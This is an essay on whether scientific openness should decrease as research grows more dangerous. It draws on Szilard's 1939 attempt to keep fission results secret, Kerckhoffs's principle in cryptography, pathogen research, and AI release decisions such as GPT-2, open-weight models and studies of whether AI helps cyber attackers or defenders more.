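# Should research become less open as it becomes more dangerous? The argument in nuclear physics, cryptography, virology and AI

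## What the argument for less openness claims

Scientists normally publish what they find, but occasionally some conclude that their field has become too dangerous for that. On 2 February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot that if a uranium nucleus gives off more than one neutron when it splits, a chain reaction would be possible, and that this might lead to bombs. Physicists in America were discussing whether to keep the subject out of the journals, and Szilard wanted Joliot's opinion. In the letter, which survives in their correspondence, Szilard stopped just short of asking Joliot not to publish. Szilard's circle made that request in a cable on 31 March.

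Similar proposals have since divided cryptographers, virologists, quantum physicists and AI developers. All of them would reduce openness, the practice of making findings, methods, data, code or working systems available to anyone who wants them. The tightening argument is that openness should decrease as a technology's capacity for harm grows. It comes up mostly over dual-use technologies, which people can use for beneficial or harmful ends. Any gain in capability (what a technology or result lets its user do) helps people pursuing either end.

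### Why publishing is the default

The American sociologist Robert Merton argued in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) that discoveries belong to the whole scientific community. The discoverer keeps only recognition, which depends on publication, so the reward system encourages scientists to publish. Those who withhold their work damage their reputations. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, whom the novelist Aldous Huxley thought "selfish and anti-social" for keeping important discoveries to himself.

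Merton also thought that publicity keeps scientists honest. He thought fraud was rare because other experts could check the results, not because scientists were unusually upright. He gave no figures for how rare it was, but the mechanism is plausible enough, and it also catches honest mistakes.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) argued in *The Republic of Science* that scientists need to see each other's results to build on them. He compared research to a giant jigsaw puzzle. If each helper works alone on a share of the pieces, few of those pieces will fit together, and if each works alone on a full duplicate set, the team will do little better than its best member. Helpers speed each other up only if they work in sight of one another, because each piece placed shows the others what has become possible next. Polanyi thought that scientists cut off from each other's results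 would go on for a while with the problems they already had, and then progress would stop.

Merton and Polanyi were describing science at its best, but in practice it is less consistently open. In AI, a field with strong norms of sharing, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) pointed out in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that few labs always publish a system that others can run. Labs often leave out the models, data or code needed for straightforward replication, for reasons that are more practical or commercial than ethical. So nobody is choosing between total openness and secrecy. Still, governments have mostly accepted that those who want to restrict research must justify it. An American panel on Soviet-era technology leaks, reporting in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), concluded that most university research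 should be unrestricted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, US policy starts from the same position. Under a presidential directive known as NSDD-189, fundamental research stays open, and classification is the proper tool where the government must restrict some of it.

### What people withhold, and by what means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, treated openness as having several dimensions, each of which comes in degrees. The labels "open" and "closed" are therefore too coarse. A lab might share its source code but not its data, or its safety techniques but not its plans, and even the most open lab doesn't broadcast its management meetings.

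A researcher can withhold any of five things about a piece of work. The first is the fact that a result exists. The second is the finding itself. By late March 1939, published papers had shown that fission releases neutrons, but Szilard still thought the number of neutrons worth hiding. The third is the method. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of quantum computer needed to break a widely used form of encryption, but not the quantum circuits that would do it. The fourth is the data or code, which can stay private when the method is public. The fifth is the working system. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI described its language model GPT-2 in print but at first withheld the full version. If a developer instead releases an AI model's trained parameters for anyone to download and run, it is called an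 open-weight model.

How much a misuser gains depends a lot on what gets out. A rival team that learns something can be done knows where to spend its effort, but it still has to do the work. Someone who obtains a working system may need hardly any skill to use it. Whittlestone and Ovadya list the skill and resources an attack requires among the factors that determine whether anyone will carry it out.

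Proponents of less openness also distinguish what someone releases from when and to whom they release it. Staged disclosure varies all three. The holder releases a result or system in steps, to more people or in more detail, and takes each step only once some condition is met. Staged release is the same practice applied to an AI model, by size, version or group of users.

The means of restriction, roughly from the weakest to the strongest, are these:

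- An author's own silence: the person who has the result doesn't publish it, or puts off publishing.
- Redaction: the author or journal publishes the paper without its sensitive details.
- Controlled access: the holder gives the withheld part only to vetted people.
- Prepublication review: the author submits the paper to an outside body for a security check before publishing it.
- Export control: a state requires a licence for sending listed goods, software or technical information to foreigners.
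- Classification: a state orders, with the force of law, that information stay secret.

Strength here means how hard a method is for an author to refuse, not how much it hides, since an author who says nothing hides more than one who redacts. People also combine these methods. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, recounts that Szilard's first plan, from 1935, combined silence with controlled access. Nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results among themselves and otherwise keep quiet. Accepting one method can also bring another into force. American export rules exempt the sharing of fundamental research only if the research is not subject to government prepublication review, so a university that agrees to a review that seems mild may lose its exemption from the stricter export rules.

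### The five premises

People who make the tightening argument seldom spell it out. In full it needs something like the following.

1. The more capable a technology is, the more harm a misuser can do with a published result.
2. Past some point, publishing helps misusers more than it helps defenders.
3. People can recognise that point before they publish.
4. Withholding works, because others who could publish the same result also hold back, or are slow to rediscover it.
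5. Someone fit to decide has the authority to withhold the result, and to release it once the reason for withholding lapses.

Premise 1 is the easiest to accept, but it gives little reason to publish less, because a more capable technology usually does more good as well, and defenders read the same journals as attackers. Rising danger becomes a reason to withhold research only if premise 2 is also true. Premise 2 may apply to only part of a result. Babbush and colleagues think that publishing the size of the quantum computer needed for an attack helps defenders, because people who overestimate it will put off replacing their encryption. They think publishing the circuits would help attackers.

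Whittlestone and Ovadya note that holding research back can concentrate power in a few wealthy groups and nations. A comparison of misusers with defenders leaves out this cost, so someone could accept premise 2 and still think publishing research is less harmful than withholding it.

Premise 3 is about timing, and people can act too late or too early. Szilard complained in 1935 that action would look premature to many people until it was too late to act. He had a point, because when he wrote to Joliot, nobody had yet shown that fission releases neutrons, and he was hoping that it didn't. OpenAI's experience with GPT-2 was the opposite. Its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), wrote in *Our principles* that the worry about releasing the model had been misplaced, though he credited the episode with teaching the company to release its systems in steps.

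Some people would start restricting publication before research reaches the danger point. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest that if much more dangerous systems are coming soon, a field may do well to develop cautious publication norms now, whether or not its present systems need them. This is an argument for practising caution early, so it doesn't require premise 2 to be true yet, but it's easy to mistake for a claim that the current result is dangerous.

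For premise 4, the harm that withholding prevents is roughly the harm a misuser would do with the result, multiplied by the chance that the misuser wouldn't have got it some other way. If rediscovery (another party independently finding the withheld result) is certain within weeks, that chance is close to zero and the size of the possible harm hardly matters, unless defenders can do something useful in those weeks. The National Academies panel included this consideration in one of its four criteria for restricting research, which required that the United States be the only source of the information, or that any friendly country which could also supply it have equally secure controls. Whittlestone and Ovadya report the sceptics' view that, given enough motivation, some other group will develop and release the technology. They answer that a delay can still be useful if people spend it building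 defences, as they commonly do in computer security.

Premise 5 requires that someone be able to withhold research and that someone be able to stop withholding it. The second requirement tends to get less attention. The cable of 31 March 1939 proposed that authors send papers to the journals as usual but that printing wait until it was certain "that no harmful consequences" were "to be feared". It's hard to see who could ever have certified that, and a condition for release that nobody can meet makes secrecy permanent, even if that isn't the intention.

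### The same argument in 1939, 2018 and 2026

Szilard made his case conditionally in his letter to Joliot. If there were enough neutrons, he wrote, there might be bombs, and these would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". He later remembered the letter as firmer than it was. In his account in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled telling Joliot that there should be no publication if neutrons turned out to be emitted and a chain reaction looked possible. In the letter itself, he wrote that no definite conclusions had been reached.

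OpenAI was founded with openness as part of its brand. In its 2018 Charter, which sets out principles for its work towards AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable tasks, OpenAI said that it was publishing most of its research at the time but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". In the same sentence, it expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. OpenAI gave no threshold for publishing less and didn't say who would judge whether one had been crossed, so it relied on premises 3 and 5 without arguing for either.

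Others shared this view in 2018. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report by 26 authors from universities, companies and policy groups, called for rethinking norms of openness in AI research, starting with options such as risk assessment before publication and central licensing of access. Altman's principles of April 2026 contain no counterpart to the Charter's sentence. They do say that OpenAI may at times have to give up some of its users' empowerment for more resilience, which could allow something similar.

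The Google quantum team went furthest by declaring that the point had already been reached. Babbush and colleagues wrote that their field had progressed to the stage where "it is prudent to stop publishing details of improved quantum cryptanalysis". They said that full transparency had been the gold standard, and that they had kept to it in earlier work on breaking another common kind of encryption. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026), the statement by Babbush and Neven that accompanied the paper, urged other research teams to do the same. They needed other teams to join them because, by premise 4, one team's restraint achieves little if the next team publishes.

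Government officials have also made the argument. In January 1982 Admiral Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, told a scientific meeting that the overlap between technological information and national security "inevitably produces tension", as quoted in Corson's *What price security*. Inman said a just balance was quite difficult to find. His version of the argument differs from Szilard's mainly in premise 5, because he was speaking for a government that already had legal power to keep some information secret.

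### Two claims that sound similar

The argument for less openness would restrict what researchers share but let the research continue. Szilard wanted the neutron experiments done as quickly as possible, and ran some of them himself. The Google team improved the attack that they then declined to describe. Never starting a line of work is a different proposal with different drawbacks, because then defenders don't get the knowledge either. Whittlestone and Ovadya treat it as a separate option. They suggest that a review at the start of a project, like the ethics review for medical studies, might steer researchers away from the worst directions and so leave less to restrict at the end. They add that this is hard in AI, because so much of the work aims at general abilities with no single use.

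The argument for less openness also differs from the claim that a firm may keep trade secrets, which rests on property and not on whether an invention could hurt anyone. Merton cites an American court decision of 1897, in a case involving the Bell telephone company, which held that an inventor "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public" simply because the invention is his. Bostrom sets out the economic defence of trade secrets, which is that firms will spend less on research if they can't profit from having an idea to themselves. He also notes that firms have a reason to be open, since talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish.

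One way to distinguish withholding research because it is dangerous from guarding a trade secret is to look at who still sees the result. The cable of March 1939 proposed sending the unpublished manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark, even though these laboratories were competitors. A firm guarding a trade secret would keep the result from its competitors first of all.

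Motives for withholding research can be mixed, and outsiders often can't tell which one is behind a decision. Whittlestone and Ovadya worried that labs could use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves, and they cite a critic who suspected that OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 to create hype. Weart writes that leading physicists in Britain similarly suspected Szilard of being after money when he patented his chain-reaction ideas in the 1930s. Szilard had taken out the patent because he could find no other way to control their use, and he persuaded the British government to make it secret.

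## Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

The security case for withholding a result depends on who would use it if it were published. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or just an idea, because a well-prepared developer who hears that fission might make a bomb can work out the details. Even repeating something already in print is hazardous if it points attackers to their best option. Bostrom catalogued these harms and deliberately didn't weigh them against the benefits of information. So calling a result an information hazard supports premise 1, that misusers can do more harm with a more capable technology, but leaves open premise 2, that past some point publishing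 helps misusers more than defenders.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for weighing whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after the dispute over GPT-2, in which OpenAI and its critics had both taken their rules from computer security, and they doubted that those rules suited AI. The framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out accidents and the ordinary benefits of publishing, so a paper could look harmful under it and still be worth publishing.

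### What attackers gain

An attacker gains little from a paper if they would have learned its contents anyway, through their own research or from another attacker. Researchers often add that another scientist will soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe do not count this possibility. They want researchers to ask what they would like the whole field to do. This rule is sensible for a field writing its norms, since otherwise every lab could justify publishing by saying that another lab would. It is less helpful to a lab whose rivals have already decided to publish.

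To use a paper, an attacker also has to notice it, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out, which might be nothing or years of laboratory work. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it. Who falls in the zone depends on what researchers publish. A scientific insight helps strong teams that had nearly reached it themselves, code helps weaker teams, and a model's trained parameters help people who couldn't afford the training.

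A developer needs some idea of who the attackers are before deciding what to withhold. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that AI risk assessments routinely describe attackers too vaguely. Zhang proposes that developers profile the attackers they have in mind before testing a model, using six attributes that include technical skill, money and the time attackers are prepared to spend.

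### What defenders gain

The same two tests apply to defenders, since a warning doesn't help people who already know of the danger or can't act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe then ask whether publication will get more people working on a fix, whether a fix exists, and how easily it spreads.

Software flaws do well on all of these criteria. The vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Shevlane and Dafoe also thought that attackers would probably find such flaws anyway, because finding a flaw is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. That reason looks weaker. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey and measurement of AI's effect on software security, cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. The fact that attackers can look for a different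 flaw is no reason to publish this one. The case for disclosing software flaws therefore rests mostly on how easy they are to patch.

Even in software security, people who find a flaw don't usually publish it straight away. They warn the vendor first and commonly give it 90 days to fix it. A patch also protects people only once they install it, and Lbath and colleagues note that in large organisations a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

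Publication helps defenders much less when the threat is a pathogen than when it is a software flaw. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and there is still no vaccine for HIV, so a paper that alerts everyone to a dangerous new virus may not bring protection any closer. Even when researchers do find a vaccine, someone has to manufacture it and give it to people one at a time. The difficulty of mounting an attack partly offsets this, because growing a virus takes more skill than running someone else's attack code. Shevlane and Dafoe don't conclude that all such work should stay secret. If scientists could develop a treatment in reasonable time, that might favour publication, and the dispute over the bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012 was partly about whether they could.

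Publication favors attackers even more in nuclear engineering. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps its reader make a bomb, but it doesn't help anyone build a better shelter against one.

People who move between fields tend to bring their publishing habits with them. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Publishing such a flaw was normal in software, where an update can often fix it, but the only complete remedy for the locks was to replace the whole system, building by building.

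### An illustration with numbers

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off between rediscovery and the speed of a fix. Suppose attackers rediscover a withheld result at a constant rate of r per month, so they wait 1/r months on average. They have the result once it is published or they rediscover it. Exposure is the number of months in which attackers have the result and defenders haven't yet fixed the problem.

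If the discoverers publish at once, defenders take the warning seriously and need 12 months to respond. Attackers have the result for that whole time, so defenders are exposed for 12 months.

If the discoverers withhold the result, defenders are less alarmed and need 20 months. Exposure now depends on the attackers' luck. If they rediscover the result after 5 months, exposure is 15 months. If they still haven't done so after 20 months, the fix arrives first and exposure is zero. In general, exposure is 20 months minus the attackers' wait, where any wait longer than 20 months counts as 20. The chance that attackers are still waiting after t months is e^(−rt). Adding up that chance over the 20 months (that is, integrating it) gives an average wait of (1 − e^(−20r))/r. Therefore:

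expected exposure = 20 − (1 − e^(−20r))/r

With r = 1/12, attackers wait about 9.7 months on average and exposure lasts about 10.3 months, so withholding is better than publication. With r = 1/2, the average wait falls to about 2 months and exposure rises to about 18, so withholding is worse. The two policies break even when 1/r is about nine months.

The result depends most on the eight months that defenders lose without a public warning. If secrecy didn't slow them down, withholding publication would shorten exposure whatever the rate of rediscovery. This is roughly true of a pathogen when publication wouldn't speed up a vaccine.

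The discoverers could also warn the defenders privately. If the defenders then work as fast as they would after publication, and nobody leaks, the 20 in the formula becomes 12. The table gives expected exposure in months under each policy, and its last row uses the 5.7% estimate.

| Rate of rediscovery | Publish at once | Withhold from everyone | Warn defenders privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 per month | 12 | 18.0 | 10.0 |
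| 1/12 per month | 12 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| 5.7% per year | 12 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Private warning does best in every row, which is why computer security settled on something like it. But it works only if the discoverer can identify defenders and trust them. Unlike a software flaw, a method for faking voices has no vendor to warn, and everyone with a telephone is a potential victim.

Several other assumptions favor one side or the other. The model treats every month of exposure as equally harmful and assumes attackers can use a result the day they get it, which makes publication look worse than it often is. It also holds r constant, although better tools should raise it over time. Secrecy might raise it too. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable and search harder. Google's team announced that it was withholding quantum circuits, so the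 others who later rediscovered them at least knew there was something to look for.

### Whether AI resembles software

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that openness protects people less in AI than in computer security. AI automates things that people do, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are hard to patch. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which is a useful habit that no software update can remove. Software might detect the fake, but running it on every call could mean surveillance, a lot of computation and false alarms about real conversations. Shevlane and Dafoe expected publication to make misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security.

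Most of the measurements since then come from software, because AI models have become good at finding flaws in it. Software is an easy test for openness, since it is where defenders have the best chance of a quick fix. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues had AI systems attack and repair the same flaws. In five software environments with no public solutions, repair scored higher than attack in two and lower in three. Even after a defender had stopped the original attack, a different attack on the software succeeded in 92 of 524 checks. The five environments were ones the researchers knew well, not a random sample, so the three-to-two split means little, but it does suggest that the balance between attack and defence varies within software.

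Project Glasswing gave defenders a capability first. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a group of large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and kept it from the public. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. Afterwards, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms.

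The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited may have fallen largely because the firms disclosed so many more flaws. In a second comparison, with large firms outside China, the number of exploited flaws didn't change. Mosk does show fairly convincingly that the extra disclosures didn't bring extra attacks. This is evidence for giving defenders a head start, but it has little bearing on whether to give everyone the model at once.

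Anthropic's partners probably had only a short head start. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (May 2026) tested whether public models could find six flaws linked to Mythos when given the files containing them. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws is a tiny sample, but rediscovery evidently wasn't automatic that spring. Then the open-weight model GLM 5.3 came out, four months after the partners got Mythos Preview. In a comparison by Anthropic that Lbath and colleagues cite, GLM 5.3 built complete attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview.

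Defenders also have trouble using everything they now know. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 newly published flaws from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 a year earlier. The time vendors took to fix a flaw hardly changed. But when finders sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers, the maintainers fixed only 5 to 26% of them, compared with 58 to 94% in more selective programmes. The programmes differ in age and in the kinds of flaw they report, so the method of reporting may not explain the whole gap. In demonstrations, models have also turned a public patch into a working attack within hours, so releasing a fix can endanger everyone who is slow to install it. Recorded attacks haven't sped up to match, but Lbath and colleagues say they can't tell from the records whether defenders are coping or attackers haven't taken up the tools at scale.

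Outside software, there is less evidence, and it is somewhat less favorable to openness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, but treats the wider question as unsettled. Zhang points out that developers can't recall an open-weight model, so they can't correct the mistake if they misjudge whether releasing it helps attackers or defenders more.

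Publication may also not draw in enough defenders. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the field rewards work on attacks more than work on defences. For some areas, the paper accepts the objection that researchers must understand threats before they can counter them, but not for areas where the threats are already familiar.

Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison has mostly held up. Even in software, finding flaws has outpaced fixing them in some places. None of these studies measures the social misuse, such as faked voices, that worried Shevlane and Dafoe most, so that part of their argument still rests mostly on plausible reasoning.

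### The case against relying on secrecy

Cryptographers have long objected to premise 2. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, one of which was that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, that a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of its keys and its designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it more briefly: "the enemy knows the system". Any secret can leak, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace. A user can change a key in moments, but changing the design means replacing every machine that uses it. On this view, if publishing a weakness would be disastrous, the system is already unsafe, and secrecy only delays the repair.

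Kerckhoffs's principle that designers should assume the enemy knows the system is excellent advice for ciphers, but it doesn't carry over to every other field. Assuming that the enemy knows a system is also different from publishing it. The principle depends on having something like a key that can be changed, and the human body has no key to change after someone publishes a better way to infect it. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argued that publishing software code brings in outsiders who improve it, while an army that published the location of its landmines would learn little in return.

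Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor at Dartmouth, raised a broader objection about what secrecy does to the people who keep it (Kantrowitz 1989). He was writing about military technology in a long peacetime rivalry. He took the phrase "weapon of openness" from the physicist Niels Bohr and used it to mean the strength a society gains from openness, minus whatever its adversaries learn. He argued that science advances by trying ideas and eliminating errors, but that powerful people are attached to some of those errors. An outsider can attack such an error in a journal if the science is open, but in a secret project the argument becomes a political fight, which the more powerful side tends to win.

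Kantrowitz thought secrecy corrupts an organisation gradually. Officials see colleagues use it to hide failures or get ahead, notice that it's safe, and copy them. A new organisation that recruits honest people in an emergency can therefore keep secrets and still work well at first. He used this to explain the successes of the Second World War, and thought the results would have been quite different if America had entered the war with a long-established secrecy system.

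Kantrowitz's best example was cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, had objected that if a few outside mathematicians published openly, their work might show other countries that those countries' codes were insecure. Kantrowitz argued that if the NSA believed other countries' best secret efforts would miss what a small open group could find, then its own secret efforts might be missing things too.

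That is a clever argument, but Kantrowitz offers little evidence for the larger claim. He appeals to the general success of open societies, which had many other advantages, and he describes few cases. He admits that researchers like him start with a strong bias towards openness. Private companies develop most of their products in secret, and secret agencies and defence contractors have worked for decades, without clear signs of decline. The decline matters to his argument because a state might reasonably accept a constant level of harm from secrecy for as long as the secret was worth keeping, whereas harm that kept growing would eventually outweigh the value of any secret. Nobody has shown whether the harm grows, and it would be hard to show because the agencies concerned don't publish their failures.

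Kantrowitz thought that the positions of submarines and the designs of missile decoys should stay secret, but that research into the science behind the decoys should be open. This is close to publishing the principle and withholding the details. His argument therefore works better as a warning against broad, permanent secrecy than as a reason to reject premise 2 in every case.

### Openness and races

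Publication can also do harm without helping any attacker. Bostrom's 2016 analysis of openness in AI is mainly about competition between developers. If they all have the same algorithms and code, they differ only in computing power and data, and more of them end up close to the leader. Suppose the leader then needs to pause for six months to make a very advanced system safe. Unless it has a long lead, a less careful rival will overtake it. The same pressure discourages any safety measure that makes the system slower or less capable.

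A close race between developers has advantages too, as Bostrom acknowledges. It makes it less likely that one small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI to itself. Openness also lets outside researchers examine a system, and they may notice dangers that its builders have convinced themselves aren't there. A developer could try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by being open early and closing later, when a race would be more dangerous. But rivals who know that it can close whenever it likes have no reason to treat its openness as a promise to share.

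Bostrom was more confident about sharing safety techniques, which he thought was clearly good provided that it didn't give away too much else. He also welcomed openness about goals, because competitors who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners. At least one safety technique is an exception, because publishing a method for detecting AI-written text can help people evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a University of Washington model that generated fake news so that researchers could study it. When the team filtered Grover's articles through its own detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector had first trained on many of them.

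### What greater capability changes

In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, greater potential harm magnifies the effect of disclosure, whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more. For example, a flaw in Facebook matters more to both attackers and defenders than the same flaw in a small website.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, reached a similar result with a game-theoretic model of a lab deciding when to release an AI system. The defender has to find a flaw, then build, test and ship a patch and wait for people to install it. The attacker needs only a working exploit, and can sometimes make one by studying the patch. In the model, giving a better AI system to both sides at once doesn't help the defender and can leave it worse off, but giving it to the defender first does help. The model assumes that the attacker has fewer steps to complete, and the figures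 for what each AI system can do came from a panel of language models, so the work is better at showing how the timing of access could matter than at measuring how much.

Real systems can also improve unevenly. Heldt and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, run with the same software tools, on 209 publicly known flaws. The earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded at 161 attacks and 175 repairs, while GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs, so nearly all the improvement was in attack. In the study's two cryptographic environments, however, repair scored higher than attack. A developer who knows only that its next model will be more capable knows that more is at stake, but still has to find out whether releasing it would help attackers or defenders more.

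## Voluntary silence among physicists, 1939 to 1940

In 1939 nobody knew of a defence against an atomic bomb, so Leo Szilard had little need to consider whether publication would help defenders. His trouble was with premises 3 and 4. He had to persuade physicists, most of whom were doubtful, that fission research was becoming dangerous, and he needed every laboratory that could get the same results to keep quiet too. His first attempt failed in April 1939. A second attempt, in 1940, mostly worked, and researchers still compare their own problems with it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, for example, has done so when discussing quantum attacks on encryption.

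### Why the number of neutrons mattered

When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split in two and release energy. This is fission, which Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin in December 1938. One fission releases far too little energy to be useful. But if it also releases neutrons, these can split more nuclei, which release more neutrons in a chain reaction.

If each fission in a chain reaction releases v neutrons on average, and a fraction f of them cause another fission, then each fission causes vf more. The reaction dies out if vf is below 1 and grows by a factor of vf at each step if it is above 1. With two neutrons per fission, more than half must split another nucleus for the reaction to grow, which is difficult because many escape and other atoms absorb many of the rest. With 3.5 per fission, 29% is enough. So anyone who learned v could judge whether a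 chain reaction was worth pursuing.

Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) found in *Nuclear Fission* that the idea of a nuclear bomb was common knowledge in 1939, but that nuclear physicists thought it too distant to examine closely. They assumed that if anyone ever built such a weapon, it would be the next generation. Because the idea was already public, Szilard tried to keep secret the measurement that would make it look urgent.

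### The argument at Columbia

In January 1939 Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to tell Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, that fission work ought to be secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked him why, he said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

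*Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) quotes Szilard's later remark that he and Fermi rarely disagreed on scientific matters, only on "principles of action in the face of the approaching war". That isn't quite right, since Szilard thought a chain reaction was much more likely than Fermi did. But more data wouldn't have settled the whole dispute. To recognise the danger point, as premise 3 requires, people need to agree on how small a chance of disaster is worth acting on, and Rabi and Fermi disagreed about that even when discussing the same ten per cent chance.

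Szilard had no job and no radium, so he borrowed $2,000 from a friend and rented a gram of it. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn exposed uranium to slow neutrons and, in one afternoon, found fast ones, which could only have come from fission. That night, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he had little doubt that "the world was headed for grief". Fermi borrowed the neutron source and found the neutrons too, using a different design. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski had found them independently at about the same time, as Szilard acknowledged in notes filed with *Book 1960*, a draft of his memoirs. According to Weart, Fermi's group and the French group were the only two doing this kind of experiment, though both believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question.

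On 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, the Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, tried to persuade Fermi to hold them back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said this was a democracy and he would abide by the majority. He agreed to have the journal delay the papers indefinitely.

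Then they heard that *Nature* had printed a note from the Paris group reporting that fission releases neutrons. Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had published how many neutrons each fission releases. He argued that if the New York group stayed silent, Joliot would have to agree to do the same, because they could read his results but not the reverse. This assumed that Joliot cared more about reading American results than about publishing first. Neither man gave way, so they left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

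### Why Paris refused

While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf sent Halban the cable of 31 March. It proposed that journals hold papers without printing them and use the date each arrived to establish priority. Weisskopf also cabled the British physicist Patrick Blackett, warning of a "remote but not negligible" chance of misuse in Europe. Blackett and his colleague John Cockcroft agreed to help. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold its future papers, and John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, joined the scheme. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went along with the plan. By early April the plan still needed the agreement of the physicists in Paris.

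The French had already stopped taking Szilard's proposal seriously. His letter of 2 February had told them to expect a cable if New York decided on anything, and when weeks passed without one they assumed that he had dropped the idea. On 4 February, Fermi had written to Joliot on other business and mentioned his own fission work but not secrecy, so the French had good reason to think he would publish.

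They also misread an American news story. In their first reply, they called the proposal very reasonable but too late, because the agency Science Service had told the press on 24 February about neutrons seen by Richard Roberts at the Carnegie Institution. Roberts had seen a harmless side effect, a few late neutrons from the radioactive fragments that fission leaves behind. But Science Service described the Paris discovery in a later release as a confirmation of his. To the French, the Americans seemed to have leaked the secret and taken the credit for it. Szilard cabled an explanation, and Joliot answered that he thought they should publish now.

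In a letter to Szilard of 19 April, Joliot said that articles already in print were his only reasons. He accepted the principle of a pact, but thought it would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question. His colleagues later remembered other reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. If others published first, the group might not get the money it needed to develop nuclear power. And nobody in Paris could quite believe in an unprecedented pact whose only visible backers were two refugees only loosely attached to Columbia. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive.

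Pegram gave up at about the same time, also because of a misunderstanding. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois, found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist there, knew the Columbia results, and concluded that they were common knowledge. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and pledged him to secrecy. The New York and Paris groups both published believing that the secret was already out, when the results they were worried about had not leaked. People who agree to keep a secret can't easily check whether the others are keeping it, so a small misunderstanding can end the agreement.

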